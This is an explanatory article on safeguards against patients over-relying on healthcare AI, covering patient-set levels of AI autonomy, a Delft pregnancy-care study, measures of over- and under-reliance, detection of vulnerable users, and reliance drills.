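# Safeguards against over-reliance on healthcare AI: referral to clinicians and patient-set levels of AI autonomy

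## What the safeguards are and where they come from

Patients now ask AI systems about symptoms, test results and treatments, and some can let a system act for them. Surveys cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial of chatbots, found that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. The advice is sometimes wrong, and sometimes the patient needs a clinician even if it is right. Researchers have therefore proposed two safeguards for patients who may delegate more to AI than is safe. The system can direct them to a clinician, and it can ask them to reconsider how much they have let the AI decide.

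A woman in the twentieth week of pregnancy, for example, might have rising blood pressure. She may be developing pre-eclampsia, a condition of persistent high blood pressure that can damage her organs and force an early delivery. Her midwife recommends a 1000 mg calcium tablet. An AI that monitors her health data can help with the dose, and she has to decide how much of that decision to give it. She could ignore the AI, enter her own intake plans and see the predicted risk for each, or choose from three plans the AI proposes. She could also wear a calcium sensor and let the AI set the dose. Ten weeks later, the same AI could help with a much harder decision, the date of an early delivery.

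Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, wrote this story and defined four levels of AI autonomy to go with it:

- L0: the patient makes no use of AI.
- L1: the AI gives the information that the patient requests, and she alone frames the request.
- L2: the AI recommends options and the patient makes the final decision.
- L3: the AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

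The levels of AI autonomy are adapted from an older ten-level scale for people who develop ideas together with a computer, and they could be divided more finely. The autonomy setting fixes the level for a given kind of decision. A patient, a clinician, or the company or hospital that provides the system may control this setting.

Patient autonomy, as distinct from AI autonomy, is the patient's ability and right to make her own health decisions. More AI autonomy need not mean less patient autonomy. A woman who understands the calcium sensor and chooses L3 because she is tired of thinking about calcium has made her own decision, and a system that refused her would reduce both her autonomy and the AI's. If a clinic offers a woman only a calculator, the AI has very little autonomy, but she doesn't have much say either. Many patients do want to make the final decision. One respondent to the survey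 in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* welcomed risk calculators but added, "in the end, I want to decide."

Over-reliance means following AI advice, or leaving a decision to AI, when the AI is wrong or a clinician is needed. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust. A patient may distrust an app and still follow it to save time or effort. They count undue delegation as over-reliance, as well as accepting a wrong answer. This matters at L3, where the patient may never see an answer to accept. A clinician may be needed even when the AI is right. For example, an AI may correctly say that a pregnant woman's headache is probably harmless, but she still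 needs somebody to take her blood pressure.

### Counting both errors

Suppose an AI advises a patient on 100 decisions and is right on 80. She follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If she decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong answer (a generous assumption), she makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions.

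If a safeguard is added, such as a warning before every answer, she might then follow 60 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The table compares both results with those of a patient who follows every AI recommendation.

| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Cases that end well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 76 | 15 | 75% | 5% | 81 |
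| Safeguard | 60 | 8 | 40% | 25% | 72 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |

The safeguard cuts over-reliance almost in half, but it leaves the patient worse off than always following the AI's advice would. Reporting only the over-reliance results would therefore make the safeguard look successful.

The safeguard may still be worthwhile, because the two errors seldom do equal harm. It spares the patient 7 wrong answers but loses her 16 right ones, so it is worthwhile when following wrong advice does more than 16/7, or about 2.3, times as much harm as missing good advice. High stakes alone do not justify it, because either error can be the deadly one. If the AI wrongly tells a patient to stay at home with a dangerous symptom, she may die, whereas if she ignores a correct "stay at home" she wastes an afternoon in a waiting room, so the ratio is far above 2.3. But if the AI correctly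 recommends an early delivery, the deadly error is ignoring it, and a safeguard that makes her warier of the AI in general could do great harm.

The sum also depends on how good the AI is. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *u* the rise in under-reliance and *o* the fall in over-reliance. The safeguard is worth having when

cost of following wrong advice ÷ cost of missing right advice > (*a* × *u*) ÷ ((1 − *a*) × *o*).

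With *a* = 0.80, *u* = 0.20 and *o* = 0.35, the threshold is the 2.3 given above. If the AI is right 95% of the time and patients react the same way, the threshold rises to about 10.9. So as the AI improves, a safeguard that slows down every patient on every question becomes harder to justify, and there is more reason to aim it at particular patients or decisions.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) puts the idea in general form. It treats reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and judges the result by expected payoff. A person can lose by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by failing to tell its good advice from its bad, and the framework separates these two losses. In the example, the safeguard helps with the second problem by widening the gap between how often she follows right answers and how often she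 follows wrong ones from 20 to 35 percentage points. She still does worse because she now follows the AI too rarely overall, at least if following a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful.

Experiments show the same trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 online workers two kinds of problem, law-school reasoning questions and photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Each participant answered alone, saw advice generated with GPT-4o, about half of it good and half bad, and answered again. One group got advice with the final answer removed, so they had to finish the reasoning or calculation themselves. In the jar task, where any move towards the advice counted as reliance, this cut over-reliance from 85% to 57% but raised under-reliance from 9% to 33%. If those rates carried over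 to an AI that is right 80% of the time, the change would prevent five or six bad decisions per 100 and lose about 19 good ones.

Over-reliance can be reduced without increasing under-reliance, though. On the reasoning questions, a one-sentence reminder to verify the advice lowered over-reliance from 56% to 44% and under-reliance from 34% to 29%. The ratio that Bo and colleagues use to combine the two improved significantly. The same reminder did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these results to medicine.

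Researchers also disagree about what to count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments compared the advice with the final decision, roughly as in the example above. Ten used a stricter method that also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a version of this method in which over-reliance occurs only when someone starts with the correct answer and abandons it for wrong advice. Suppose the patient above had started out mistaken in 9 of the 15 cases where she followed a wrong answer. The strict method would count only the other 6 as over-reliance, although she ends up with a wrong answer in all 15. The remaining two experiments examined whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful.

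The strict method isolates the AI's effect on a person's judgement, which is what a psychologist wants to know. For patient safety, the looser count seems more useful, since people often turn to an AI because they have no answer themselves. Both methods have also been hard to apply to patients because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, often on tasks in which they had no stake, and the most common settings were education and business. Attempts in these experiments to improve reliance had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect.

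Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these methods fit chatbots poorly, because a conversation has no single moment at which the user accepts or rejects advice. She may believe the diagnosis, ignore the dose, and ask more questions prompted by the first reply. They suggest judging reliance by outcome instead. On their definition, a person over-relies if she relies on the system and does not get the result she needed, and under-relies if she goes without it and misses a result that only the system would have given her. This suits open-ended use, but medical outcomes can take weeks to appear and good advice is sometimes followed by a bad outcome, so an outcome measure needs many patients to be informative.

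### The study behind the proposal

The two safeguards appear together in the work of Kim and colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, who were part of a project that builds "digital twins" for pregnancy care. A digital twin here is a computer model of one patient, updated with her health data. The project aims to predict high blood pressure in pregnancy and find suitable ways to tell women about it, according to TU Delft's *MY DIGITAL TWIN*. The researchers wanted to know how much of a decision patients would leave to such a system, so they built mock tools, put them into an interactive story, and let women choose what to do at each turn.

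The story addresses the reader as "you" and starts before conception. The first real decision, about the calcium tablet, comes in week 20 and is low-risk. The high-risk decision comes in week 30, when the danger of pre-eclampsia has grown and the woman has to consider when to deliver early. The baby may die or suffer severe complications if she delivers too soon, but she may suffer lasting organ damage if she waits too long. The team chose the weeks with gynaecologists to make the dilemma realistic.

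Three mock tools represented L1 to L3. The Calculator (L1) showed the woman the predicted risks of a calcium plan or delivery date she entered. The Virtual Advisor (L2) proposed plans or dates and discussed alternatives with her. The Virtual Doctor (L3) set her calcium dose using a sensor on her body. In the second decision, it fixed the delivery date once it had identified the best one with 95% certainty, then sent the date to her gynaecologist. Kim and colleagues designed the Virtual Doctor to provoke, but to keep people from rejecting it out of hand, they required the woman to approve its activation and let her stop or override a decision before the system carried it out. Their L3 is therefore milder than an AI that acts without such approval or a chance to override it.

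Participants watched videos of the tools, so that everyone saw the same thing, and then picked one of eight ways to decide. They could decide alone, use any of the three tools alone, use any of them together with the midwife or gynaecologist, or follow the clinician without the AI.

Twelve women aged 30 to 39 took part in interviews. All had been pregnant in the Netherlands within the past three years, and one still was. Another 17 women went through the same story in an anonymous online survey. The team excluded two of these 17 who had little confidence in their choices, which left 27 women and 54 choices.

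| Level chosen | Low risk (calcium) | High risk (delivery date) | Women with past complications, both decisions | Women without, both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no AI | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| L1, Calculator | 11 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| L2, Virtual Advisor | 9 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| L3, Virtual Doctor | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total choices | 27 | 27 | 22 | 32 |

The women mainly split between the Calculator and the Advisor when the risk was low, but most chose the Advisor when it was high. One interviewee liked the Calculator for calcium because she could check everything herself, but disliked it for the delivery date because she might miss the one good option among so many possibilities.

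The totals don't show how differently individual women reacted when the risk rose. Ten wanted more AI autonomy, eight wanted less, and nine didn't change their preference. Three of the four who had let the Virtual Doctor manage their calcium stepped down to the Advisor for the delivery. Three survey respondents who had used AI for the calcium chose not to use it for the delivery, and because they were anonymous, nobody could ask them why. A single rule for high-risk decisions, such as "patients prefer more help when it matters", would be wrong for nearly a third of this group.

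Almost all the women wanted a clinician involved. Of the 24 who used AI for the calcium decision, six did so without the midwife. Everyone who used AI for the delivery decision also involved the gynaecologist, including the two who chose the Virtual Doctor. The interviewees tended to think that AI draws on information about the average woman, whereas a midwife knows them personally after hearing about their pain and stress over several months. Referral, the first safeguard, would therefore give most of these women what they had already asked for. The patients who need it are those who would otherwise skip the clinician, and the study contains only six such choices, all about calcium tablets.

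Women who had complications in an earlier pregnancy relied more on the AI. They chose L3 in 4 of 22 choices, compared with 2 of 32 for the other women, and never chose L0 (no AI), which the others chose eight times. Those eight choices came from only six women. Counting women instead of choices, none of the 11 with earlier complications refused AI at least once, compared with 6 of the 16 others. A Fisher exact test on these counts gives a borderline p-value of about .05. The difference doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, because a woman who has had pre-eclampsia has more to gain from close monitoring and may be right to want it.

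### How much the numbers can bear

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that their findings need checking in larger groups. They recruited the survey respondents through local universities and parents' groups on social media, which hardly reach the patients people worry about most. None of the interviewees had complications at the time, so they were imagining the situation. The number of women with past complications is given as ten in the description of the participants but eleven in the results.

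A more serious problem for studying over-reliance is that the story always ended well. Whatever a woman chose, the next page congratulated her and reported a healthy pregnancy. The team did this on purpose, to see what people would want from an AI they had every reason to trust. But no participant ever received wrong advice, so nobody could over-rely in the sense defined above, even by choosing L3. The design also can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of order. Every woman made the calcium decision first and learned that it had gone well before she faced the delivery. Some of the move towards the Advisor may reflect that success rather than the higher stakes.

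To show that women prefer L2 to L1 when the risk is high, Kim and colleagues compared the 11 and 9 choices at low risk with the 4 and 16 at high risk and reported a chi-square of 5.23 with p = .0022. The chi-square is correct for those four numbers, but the p-value is wrong. With one degree of freedom, the standard table of *χ2 distribution critical values* lists 5.02 at p = .025 and 5.41 at p = .02, so 5.23 corresponds to about .022. The error looks like a slip of one decimal place. They also report N = 20, although the comparison covers 40 choices.

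Even the p-value of .022 is too favourable, because the ordinary chi-square test assumes that observations are independent, and here the same women answered twice. For such paired data, *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the people who changed their answers. Eight women moved from the Calculator to the Advisor and two moved the other way. The exact version of the test gives p ≈ .11. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of methods for evaluating medical AI, describes a less conservative version, called mid-p, as often preferable in small samples. It gives about .07. The shift may well be real, but 27 women are too few to establish it.

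A newer survey, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), found that medicine and physical health were among the areas where respondents wanted the least automation, and that they wanted even less in mental health. Across all the situations in the survey, respondents trusted a human working with an AI about as much as a human alone, and trusted both more than an AI alone. That fits the Delft women's wish for a clinician at their side. The survey doesn't show who wants L3, because an average across respondents could hide a minority who would hand over everything.

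### What Kim and colleagues proposed

The safeguards appear in a few sentences of section 5.2.2 of the paper, which is about respecting patients' preferences "with caution". Kim and colleagues write that stress, health history, and a low interest in taking part in medical decisions could lead a patient to over-rely on AI. Such a patient relies on it for something else she values, above all peace of mind.

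The interviews give this some support, though it comes mostly from one person. She had had gestational diabetes, expected to find the situation in the story very stressful, and had become less active in decisions about her own care. "The less you can do, the better," she told the interviewer. Because she had all three risk factors, her case cannot show which of them matters. She is also one of the three interviewees who chose the Virtual Doctor for calcium and stepped down to the Advisor for the delivery, because she wanted more room for discussion. Stress affected another interviewee differently. She feared that constant information would make her nervous and wanted to use the digital twin only in the last stage of pregnancy, so she is more likely to rely on it too little than too much. The list of risk factors is best read as a set of reasonable guesses, and later studies provide more information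 about who over-relies.

Earlier work on clinical AI mostly tried to prevent over-reliance by training users and explaining the system's predictions, so that people's trust would match what the AI could do. Kim and colleagues suggest also taking account of the patient's psychological state, health history and beliefs about health. If these suggest she is highly vulnerable, they say the system should take more care before accepting her decision. For example, it could redirect her to discuss the decision with a clinician, or occasionally ask her to revisit the level of AI autonomy she chose, to confirm it or say whether she is still satisfied with it.

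The first of these is a referral, which can be anything from a line of advice to a booked appointment. It is called a handoff when the system itself connects the patient to a clinician and passes on her case. A referral concerns one decision and brings in somebody who may know better, but it takes up that person's time. The second is a reconsideration prompt, which concerns the autonomy setting that may govern hundreds of later decisions. It brings in nobody new, so the patient who chose L3 when she was exhausted has to judge for herself whether that was wise.

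In the 100-case example, it would be ideal to refer only the 15 cases where the patient follows a wrong answer, but no system can do this, because one that could identify those answers as wrong could correct them. Referral has to depend on other signs, such as the kind of decision or the patient's state, so it will send some people to a clinician unnecessarily and miss others who need one. This is presumably why the proposal puts so much emphasis on vulnerability.

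The argument for the prompt has stronger support in the interviews, because several women expected to change their minds. Two who had first turned the AI down wanted to use it after seeing the tools. A third planned to reassess it in her next pregnancy, in case it had become more like the Virtual Doctor. A fourth was ready to stop using it after one piece of wrong advice, which could easily become under-reliance if the AI were usually right. Kim and colleagues compare the prompt to the periodic check-ins between doctors and patients that other authors recommend when a treatment decision is based on provisional preferences. They suggest that the AI could start these check-ins, because clinicians have little time for them.

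These examples also show a weakness, since two of the four women changed their minds in favour of the AI. Asking a patient whether she is happy with her setting may lead her to raise it as readily as lower it, and raising it seems more likely after a run of good advice. Whether asking reduces over-reliance depends on the question, its timing, and what the patient has seen the AI do by then.

Kim and colleagues did not build or test either safeguard, or show one to participants. They do not say how a system would recognise a vulnerable patient, how often it should prompt her, or what should happen if she ignores the referral. They also recommend variable autonomy, in which the level can change during use, and want the patient and care provider to agree on it when the risk is high. They say patients share responsibility for how they use an AI that can be wrong at any time. This is hard to reconcile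 with safeguards meant for people too stressed or ill to carry much responsibility, and they do not resolve the conflict. In March 2026, *Rethinking Health Agents* (2026) still listed as future research the question the Delft team had started from, which was what levels of AI autonomy people prefer for which health decisions.

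## Which patients over-rely on AI, and how a system could tell

The best-documented cause of over-reliance on AI is that people, nearly all of them, often can't tell a wrong medical answer from a right one. Kim and colleagues suspected that stress, health history and a low interest in medical decisions also lead patients to over-rely on it.

### Why patients follow wrong advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025). They took 150 anonymous questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments, each with 100 online participants, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers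 and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. Each participant saw ten of these, picked at random.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
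| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. The differences in the last two rows are not statistically significant. In the third experiment, which labeled the answers at random, the label "Doctor" raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers but not in the low-accuracy ones, so participants did notice quality to some extent.

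The "low accuracy" group included answers that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe", so some people who accepted a low-accuracy answer accepted something partly right. The participants were also only imagining themselves as the patient, were mostly under 50, and could not ask a follow-up question.

People did better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 adults. They rated five wrong chatbot answers as accurate 23% of the time, compared with 75% for the right answers. Only 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision, the more dangerous complaint. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write inaccurate answers on request and classified them without a clinician's check, whereas GPT-3 made its mistakes unprompted. Errors made on request may be easier to spot. Results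 for patients using a current model are probably closer to those of Shekar and colleagues, because the mistakes that remain in a good model are the plausible ones.

Medical training only partly protects people from over-relying on AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

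How an AI presents its advice can make its errors harder to resist. Tone seems to matter little, since participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Citations have a much larger effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared the answers of 46 physicians before and after they saw a language model's advice. Physicians who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no citation, but only 35% if it had one. Citations helped when the physician was wrong and the AI was right, raising the share who switched answers from 34% to 77%.

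*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. Adding explanations and a breakdown of the AI's advice to its overall recommendation made participants more likely to follow the AI, but no better at telling when they should. They followed right advice more often (77%, up from 68%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35%, down from 44%). Total performance still rose because the AI was right in three quarters of the trials. Neither experiment used patients, and *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent language by itself has this effect.

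Kim and colleagues mainly had in mind relief from stress as a cause of over-reliance, but the experimental evidence for it is thin and indirect. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people who are anxious about something unrelated ask other people for advice more often, but that anxiety about technology makes people distrust advice from AI. A frightened patient may therefore rely on AI if she is comfortable with technology, but reject good advice from it if she dislikes computers.

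The closest evidence on decision fatigue is about how hard the questions are. In three experiments, *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* found that people increasingly preferred an algorithm's advice to a crowd's as the questions got harder. An exhausted patient presumably finds every question harder, but the experiments did not vary how tired people were. Risk appears to reduce reliance. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI Health Consultation Across Symptom-Severity Scenarios*, surveyed 2,009 Chinese adults, who relied on AI readily for low-risk information but much less once a decision involved serious consequences. A grave illness makes decisions both harder and riskier, and these results don't show which effect is stronger.

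Other patients rely on AI because they can't get to a doctor. This is hard to test by experiment, so the evidence comes from diaries and surveys. In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks, who used language models for company and emotional support as well as for help with decisions and medical jargon. They connect this use with scarce care, limited information and stress. Patients who do have a doctor seem to use chatbots differently. In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, Alzghaibi (2026) surveyed 475 people with diabetes or high blood pressure, most of them highly educated. Two thirds felt comfortable relying on a chatbot alongside professional care, but only 41% agreed that it helped them decide when they needed a professional.

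Lack of access to care also limits what any safeguard can do. A patient who can't reach a doctor may have no better option than to follow an AI's mediocre answer. She is still over-relying on the AI if she needs a clinician, but telling her to see one won't help unless one is available.

Finally, over-reliance may come from habit. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* uses the term "learned dependency" for habitual reliance that grows through repeated reinforcement, often at the expense of independent thinking. Each time a convenient answer turns out well, the user has less reason to check the next one. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect in their experiment by making the first ten suggestions correct, to give the system credibility, before introducing errors. Denecke and Gabarron, however, found no significant link between trust and earlier use of chatbots for medical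 advice. If anything, people who had never used one trusted the advice slightly more. But whether someone has ever asked a chatbot a medical question is a crude measure of habit, so this finding doesn't rule out habit as a cause.

### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable situations

Most of these causes can affect anyone, but regulators and research ethics committees tend to protect vulnerable people by listing categories, such as children, older adults, people with psychiatric diagnoses and people who struggle to understand health information. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that such lists are a poor basis for protection by AI systems. The lists could be extended indefinitely, and their categories overlap. A 78-year-old with heart failure who lives alone and has just lost a spouse belongs to several, and a system would have to apply either the strictest rule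 or whichever it matched first. Vulnerability also changes over time, since bad news from a doctor or the end of a marriage can make a robust person vulnerable within weeks. Finally, labels carry a stigma and give others a reason to override what a patient says she needs.

Xu and colleagues propose looking for vulnerable situations instead. They define a situation as a combination of the user's condition, the content of the conversation, the relationship forming between user and system, and product features such as permanent memory. They distinguish five types, which can occur together.

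| Situation | How harm arises | What a system might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A soothing reply delays urgent help | Injury or acute symptoms |
| Emotional | Small misjudgements have large effects on someone in distress | Repeated requests for reassurance |
| Cognitive | The system agrees with a false belief | Questions with a preferred answer |
| Autonomy | Decisions pass from the user to the system | Handing over important choices |
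| Relational | The system displaces other people | Distress when it is unavailable |

The autonomy situation most closely resembles that of a patient who leaves her decisions to an AI at L3. It is hard for the patient herself to recognise, because someone who has gradually handed over her judgement may be quite content with doing so.

The framework draws on two philosophical accounts. The bioethicist Florencia Luna describes vulnerability as a set of layers, each of which makes a person vulnerable to something in particular under certain conditions and can come and go. For the pregnant woman with rising blood pressure, her condition is one layer, fear left over from an earlier pregnancy might be another, and a two-hour drive to the clinic is a third. A midwife who answers the phone at night removes much of the third layer without restricting the woman, an option that a label such as "high-risk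 patient" would hide.

Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability is part of being human, since everyone can fall ill. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from a response that was meant to help. For example, an AI that calms an anxious patient every time she asks may leave her needing to ask more often. A safeguard can also make her more vulnerable if it locks her out of the AI when the clinic is closed at night.

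Some evidence supports the doubts about group labels. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust in the chatbot's advice and age (p = 0.333) or self-rated health literacy, or confidence in understanding health information (p = 0.226). Attitudes don't seem to predict much either. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports an experiment in which an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, regardless of their views on AI in general or how reliable they thought this system was. Shen and colleagues found that people with good digital skills used AI more but also scrutinised it more, so the same trait can both raise and lower the risk of over-reliance.

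The survey by Denecke and Gabarron is weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. Only 6 of the 115 participants rated their health literacy as low, and recruitment stopped at age 65. The confidence interval for literacy allows trust to rise by up to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for each step down the five-step literacy scale, or up to 1.2 points from top to bottom. The analysis also combined trust in right and wrong advice. If people with higher health literacy trust right answers more and wrong answers less, the average could show no effect even though literacy protects against over-reliance.

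Groups matter more for predicting who will be harmed. A vulnerable user is someone for whom over-reliance is more likely or more harmful, and the surveys of trust cover only the likelihood. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined the harm. Professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability for the study, the last with several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness. A language model then rated the safety of health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") when rated without information about the user, but the same advice scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated for a highly vulnerable user. The researchers did not check the model's ratings against experts', so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

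Xu and colleagues would still consider which group a patient belongs to. For children in particular, they expect the main danger not to be visible in any single conversation. Group membership should therefore raise the starting level of protection, while the response should depend on the situation. This seems right, but it makes detection harder, because a system has to keep checking for situations after recording someone's age once.

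### What a system could look at

The most obvious method is to ask the patient how she is coping, whether she has a clinician to talk to, and how much she wants to decide herself. This intrudes least on her privacy, since she chooses what to reveal, and people seem willing to mention the facts that matter for safety. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular users of language models which of 14 personal facts they would include in a request for advice, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safety. For health questions, the users' top five and the professionals' top five had 4.5 facts in common on average. However, these were stated intentions, and asking fails with patients who don't see the problem. Many people with eating disorders, for example, experience their behaviour as progress towards a goal. Other patients will learn which answers trigger restrictions and avoid them.

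Asking is also useless unless the system uses the answer. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 97 real questions from an online eating disorder forum. They put each question to three open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6), alone and with 16 versions of a short user biography. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 against criteria based on a clinical list of harms. When the biography stated an eating disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points. The models almost never refused to answer, so the gain came from better replies. They did worse in one category, becoming less likely to challenge stereotyped ideas about who has an eating disorder.

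Kempermann and colleagues found a similarly modest improvement. Including up to five personal facts in the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, about a point below the score that the judge gave without knowing the user. Both studies scored single replies and did not measure what patients did next. When a clinician checked a sample of Wang and colleagues' scores, the scoring model had more often been too lenient than too strict.

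A health record can supply information that patients forget or don't want to repeat, such as diagnoses, medicines and earlier complications. An AI run by a hospital may already have access to it, while a general chatbot usually does not. The record is good at showing who would suffer most from a mistake but is a poor guide to who is about to make one, because it changes only when somebody updates it and leaves out temporary problems such as a bad night's sleep. It also misses undiagnosed conditions, and it would flag a woman with well-managed diabetes even if she knows more about insulin than the AI does. Using the record this way is a serious intrusion on privacy, because a hospital would be reusing data that patients gave for treatment to judge how they make decisions.

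Conversation provides more up-to-date signals. A patient may write that she can't think straight, ask the same question five times, or tell the AI to just decide. Current models do not reliably pick up such hints. The forum questions that Wang and colleagues used often contained jargon that points to an eating disorder, such as an abbreviation for "ultimate goal weight". Yet the models gave high-risk replies about twice as often when they received only the question as when they also received a biography.

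The models also reacted to the wrong cues. For otherwise identical questions, replies to users with a low body mass index were about 15 points safer than replies to users with a high one for Gemma and GLM, and 25 points safer for Qwen. Women got somewhat safer replies than men, and white users somewhat safer replies than Black or Asian users. This fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin white women, and a detector with the same bias would miss many of the people it was meant to find.

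Checking conversations for signs of vulnerability can also require an intrusive profile of the user. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) evaluates replies by having a model summarise a user's circumstances from past chats and then judge whether a reply is safe for that user. The summary may cover mental health, disabilities, sexual orientation, income and debt. This may be acceptable in a research project, but a company that kept such a profile of every user in order to protect them would hold data that insurers and employers would want.

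Patterns of use are the most direct measure of reliance. Without needing a diagnosis, a system could record how often a patient accepts a recommendation within seconds, whether she ever opens the sources, how many decisions she has moved to L3, and whether she has stopped contacting her clinic. But the patient in the earlier example who followed every recommendation got 80 decisions out of 100 right, nearly as many as the patient who used some judgement. Quick acceptance is a warning sign only if the AI is often wrong about that kind of question. Heavy use may just mean that the patient has a complicated illness.

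Detecting over-reliance from usage data also conflicts with protecting privacy. Xu and colleagues want a system to infer as little as possible about the user and to discard each assessment once the situation has passed. But they also say that growing dependence is visible only across many conversations, and a system that keeps no records can't detect that a patient has handed over one decision after another for several months. A possible compromise is to keep counts of delegated decisions for a few months and store no conclusions about the patient, though even counts reveal something about the patient.

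### What a flag can justify

Suppose a system combines these signals and screens 1,000 users, of whom 100 are vulnerable. Its sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. Its specificity is 90%, so it also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. More than half of its 170 flags are therefore mistakes. These rates are hypothetical and probably generous, given how poorly the models tested by Wang and colleagues detected implicit cues.

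| Per 1,000 users | Flagged | Vulnerable among the flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable, detector as above | 170 | 80 (47%) | 20 |
| 20 vulnerable, same detector | 114 | 16 (14%) | 4 |
| 500 vulnerable, same detector | 450 | 400 (89%) | 100 |
| 100 vulnerable, stricter detector (50% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 59 | 50 (85%) | 50 |

The same detector could therefore work well in a specialist clinic, where many patients are vulnerable, and badly in a general chatbot. Even a correct flag doesn't mean the patient is over-relying on the AI. If a quarter of the 80 vulnerable people would over-rely on the AI for a given decision, a safeguard could help at most 20 of the 170 people it reaches, or 12%.

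That is enough to justify a mild safeguard, such as one extra question ("do you have someone you can talk this over with?"), which takes the 90 people flagged by mistake a few seconds each to answer. It isn't enough to justify taking L3 away or making a patient wait for an appointment, because the system would be restricting those 90 people by mistake. A more intrusive safeguard needs a stricter detector, but the one in the last row of the table misses half of the vulnerable users. A designer could use both, with a loose threshold for asking questions and a strict one for limiting what the patient can do.

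If vulnerability comes and goes, a system has to check people often, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. With 90% specificity and ten independent checks, it would wrongly flag about 65% of never-vulnerable users at least once. The checks would not be fully independent in practice, so the true figure would be lower, but a lasting flag should still require signs of vulnerability on more than one occasion.

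The 20 missed users may not be a random selection either. Suppose that half of the 100 vulnerable users fit the stereotype of their condition, and that the detector catches 48 of those 50 but only 32 of the other 50. Its sensitivity is still 80%, but 18 of the 20 people it misses do not fit the stereotype. A developer who publishes only the overall figure would not notice this. Because any detector misses some vulnerable users, the protection that unflagged users get has to be good enough for a vulnerable person.

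### Planting errors to test reliance

A system could test people directly instead of guessing from signals. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving users deliberately wrong AI advice to see whether they notice. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The organisation first decides what kind of mistake to plant and assesses the risk, then runs the drill, checks for harm, and warns or trains the people who failed.

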